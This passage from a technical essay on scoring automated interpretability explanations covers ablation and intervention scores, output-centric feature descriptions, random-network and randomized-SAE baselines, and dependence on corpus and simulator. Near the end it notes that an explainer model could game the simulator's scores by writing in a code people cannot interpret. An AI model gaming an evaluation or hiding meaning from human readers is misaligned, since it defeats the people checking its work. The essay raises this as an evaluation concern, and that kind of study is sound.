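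The score gives most weight to the firings that most affect the model's output. Suppose a unit fires equally strongly on 100 tokens, and its mean activation is close to zero. Missing a firing shifts the output by 0.1 on 10 of those tokens and by 0.001 on the other 90, so the reference causes a total shift of 1.09. A simulator that predicts only the 10 influential firings leaves a shift of 0.09 and scores 0.92. One that predicts only the other 90 scores 0.08, despite a recall of 90%.

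Correlation and ablation scores can be closely related in practice. Oikarinen and Weng measured both on the image classifier ResNet-50. The SigLIP version of their Linear Explanations had an average correlation of 0.377 but an average ablation score of only 0.073. A version that used human labels had an average correlation of 0.292 and an average ablation score of 0.043.

On average, the low ablation scores are about what we would expect from the correlations, so they added little information. The researchers measured output shifts by the absolute change in the classifier's loss, which is roughly proportional to the activation error when errors are small. A well-scaled simulation with correlation *r* leaves errors about √(1 − *r*²) times as large as those from always predicting the mean activation. The expected ablation score is therefore about 1 − √(1 − *r*²), or 0.074 and 0.044 for the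 two methods.

Ablation scoring also doesn't test whether an explanation describes the unit's effect. If the simulated activations are perfect, the output doesn't change and the score is 1, whatever effect the unit has. Bills and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires on periods. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or help count sentences. The explanation "fires on periods" would get a perfect score in both cases.

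*Intervention scoring*, from Paulo and colleagues, tests a description of the effect itself. The evaluator generates text with and without an intervention on the feature, then uses a language model to compute how probable the explanation *z* is after each text:

intervention score = E[log *p*(*z* given text with the intervention)] − E[log *p*(*z* given text without it)].

A strong enough intervention can make the model produce the same output every time, which is trivial to describe. Comparisons therefore need interventions of equal strength, measured by how much they change the model's output probabilities.

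On Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. This suggests that some features are easier to describe by their effects than by the text that activates them. One feature, for example, made the model produce words about reputation but had a detection score of only 0.6. The correlation doesn't show that good activation forecasts are bad effect forecasts, because each feature had separate explanations for its activating text and its effects.

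Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared three sources of evidence for an explainer:

- **Activating text:** the passages that most activate the feature.
- **Vocabulary projection:** the tokens that the feature's direction promotes or suppresses most.
- **Token change:** the tokens whose scores change most when the researchers amplify the feature on 32 random prompts.

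In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five, which is a lenient standard. In the output test, a judge read three sets of text, one generated with the feature amplified and two with random other features amplified, and picked the set that fit the description.

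Descriptions based on activating text usually did better on the input test and worse on the output test, often by large margins. Combining all three sources generally gave the best results on both. On the output test, accuracy reached about 66% for SAE features of the model's main internal state and 45–50% for features of its MLP layers, which contain its neurons. Guessing gives 33%, so these accuracies correspond to skill scores of about 0.49 and 0.18–0.25.

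Together, the two kinds of description can also reveal a role that neither reveals alone. For example, one feature fired on text about business competition and promoted words about war, which makes sense for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

These results can fit the premise that explanations are forecasts if an explanation contains two forecasts, one of when the unit fires and one of what happens to the output when it does. *ADAG* (2026) already uses its explainer to write a separate description of each. For the output description, the explainer is given possible next tokens, each with a score from −10 to 10 for how strongly the neuron promotes or suppresses it. A simulator could use this description to predict the scores of new tokens, and the evaluator could measure the skill of those predictions against a forecast that always gives the average score.

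Existing effect scores could also use more forecasting methods. *FADE* (2025) combines activation-based metrics with a causal one called *faithfulness*, and reports that methods relying on a single metric often give incomplete or misleading descriptions. *Semantic Regexes* explains that a language model rates how well steered text matches the description as 0, 1 or 2, and that the evaluator discards every 1. Asking the model for a probability instead would keep the uncertain cases in the score.

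### Random networks and random directions

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some of the models were fully trained and others had random weights. A further control gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so no token had a consistent representation.

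For the larger models, fuzzing scores were similar for trained and random networks, while the control was near chance. The trained and random scores differed more for smaller models. The control's result is some evidence that the language model scoring the explanations wasn't just relying on cues in how the software marked the passages, because such cues would probably have raised the control's score too.

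The high scores for random networks are probably correct. A random network still represents each word consistently, so an SAE can find a feature that fires on "papers" or "trainers", and a short explanation can forecast its activation well. In the random networks, explanations generally did worse for features that fired on many different tokens, but the trained networks had some features of this kind with good explanations.

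A stricter forecast score could probably separate these cases by measuring skill against a table of the unit's average activation on each token. Calibration and proper scoring rules alone wouldn't separate them, because an explanation such as "fires on *papers*" can support calibrated and accurate forecasts. If a feature always fires on one word, its explanation can't improve on the table, so its skill can't be positive. The precise "stop" explanation, by contrast, had a skill of 1 against its table. If features of trained networks show more skill on average, the score would detect some of what training added. However, single-word features in trained networks would have no positive skill, even if training produced them.

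Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomized parts of the SAE. They tested three restricted versions, mainly on Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | What stays random | What training can change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | The directions that rebuild the internal state | When features fire |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Roughly, those same directions | When features fire, and the directions within a limit |
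| Frozen encoder | The directions that determine activations | Firing thresholds and decoder directions |

The scoring method was similar to detection and used 50 firing and 50 random silent passages for each of 200 features. One type of SAE had an average accuracy of 0.90 when fully trained and 0.88 with a soft-frozen decoder. The trained SAE's skill is 0.80 relative to guessing, but only (0.90 − 0.88) / (1 − 0.88), or about 0.17, relative to the soft-frozen version.

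The soft-frozen version is only partly random. Each direction can turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8), and the encoder, which determines when features fire, trains freely. The frozen encoder is therefore the more relevant baseline for activation forecasts. The scores did separate the SAEs in that comparison, with only about 30% of the frozen-encoder SAE's features scoring above 0.7.

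A stricter forecast score may not distinguish the trained SAE from the soft-frozen one. Near misses might show that one set of explanations is less precise, but nobody seems to have tested this. If it is equally easy to describe when the features in each SAE fire, both SAEs deserve high scores. Both use a trained language model, so even a partly random SAE can have features for concepts that the model learned. For example, one of the restricted SAEs had a feature for expressions about future events and deadlines.

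Causal tests don't necessarily solve the problem either. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether changing SAE features could make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about the city. For one type of SAE, the fully trained version scored about 0.72–0.74, and the soft-frozen version matched or exceeded it. The frozen-decoder version scored lower, at 0.57–0.62, as did the frozen-encoder version, at 0.63. Paulo and colleagues found that intervention scores differed between a trained SAE and a randomly initialized one, but that distinction is easier because the random SAE had no training.

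Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general. A high score can still mean that an explanation describes its unit well. To claim that the SAE found the model's own concepts, a researcher should also show that the SAE clearly outperforms these baselines.

### Other text and other readers

A forecast can also fail when the text changes. In the SAE where 15% of features never fired on a sample of web text, only 1% never fired on the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 features that Neuronpedia's data listed as never firing and built prompts from their output-based descriptions. A constant forecast of 0% would have been perfect for all of these features on the original text, but the prompts activated 62% of those from the main internal state and 9% of those from the MLP. However,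 73% of the features that the prompts activated fired on a prompt containing only a start-of-text marker and one other token, so many of them may still rarely fire in ordinary use.

In the "stop" example, the broad explanation's score depends on the collection of text. The cautious reader of that explanation forecasts a 20% chance of firing because "don't" or "won't" precedes "stop" in 20% of cases. The average Brier penalty on windows with "stop" is then 0.16. In a collection of song lyrics where "don't" or "won't" precedes "stop" in 80% of cases, the same forecast has an average penalty of 0.52. The precise explanation names the words that make the feature fire, so its penalty is 0 in both collections.

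An explanation that predicts a unit's activation well on one corpus may not do so on another, just as a weather forecaster's record in one climate may not carry over to a different one. Evaluators can name the corpus they used and test the explanation on a second one without refitting anything. An explanation that keeps its skill when the mix of text changes is more likely to describe what triggers the unit, although it could still fail on a third corpus.

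The score also depends on the simulator. Oikarinen and Weng warn that an explainer could get a high score by writing in a code that people can't interpret, or by misunderstanding a concept in the same way as the simulator. They recommend using different models for the two roles and choosing a simulator whose judgments match people's. According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI's team checked for hidden codes by asking people to compare explanations, and people preferred those with higher scores. This is reassuring about the average explanation, but an explainer trained directly on a simulator's scores has more opportunity to learn such a code.

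Ordinary vagueness may be a more common problem. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of OpenAI's explanations. Another explanation, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", does not make clear whether question marks count. A simulator may consistently apply the reading that fits the unit while a person applies the other. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might help. *Semantic Regexes* moves towards this with a structured language for descriptions, which leaves readers less to guess but requires them to learn the notation.

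The most direct way to test how much an explanation helps people is to have them make the forecasts. One group could read the explanation and another could work without it, and the difference in their skill on the same windows would show how much it helps. A third group could see only examples of activating text. *Beyond Top Activations* describes a similar earlier study, in which people predicted a neuron's activations from example inputs without any description. If the third group did as well as the first, the explanation would save reading time but wouldn't improve people's forecasts more than the examples do.
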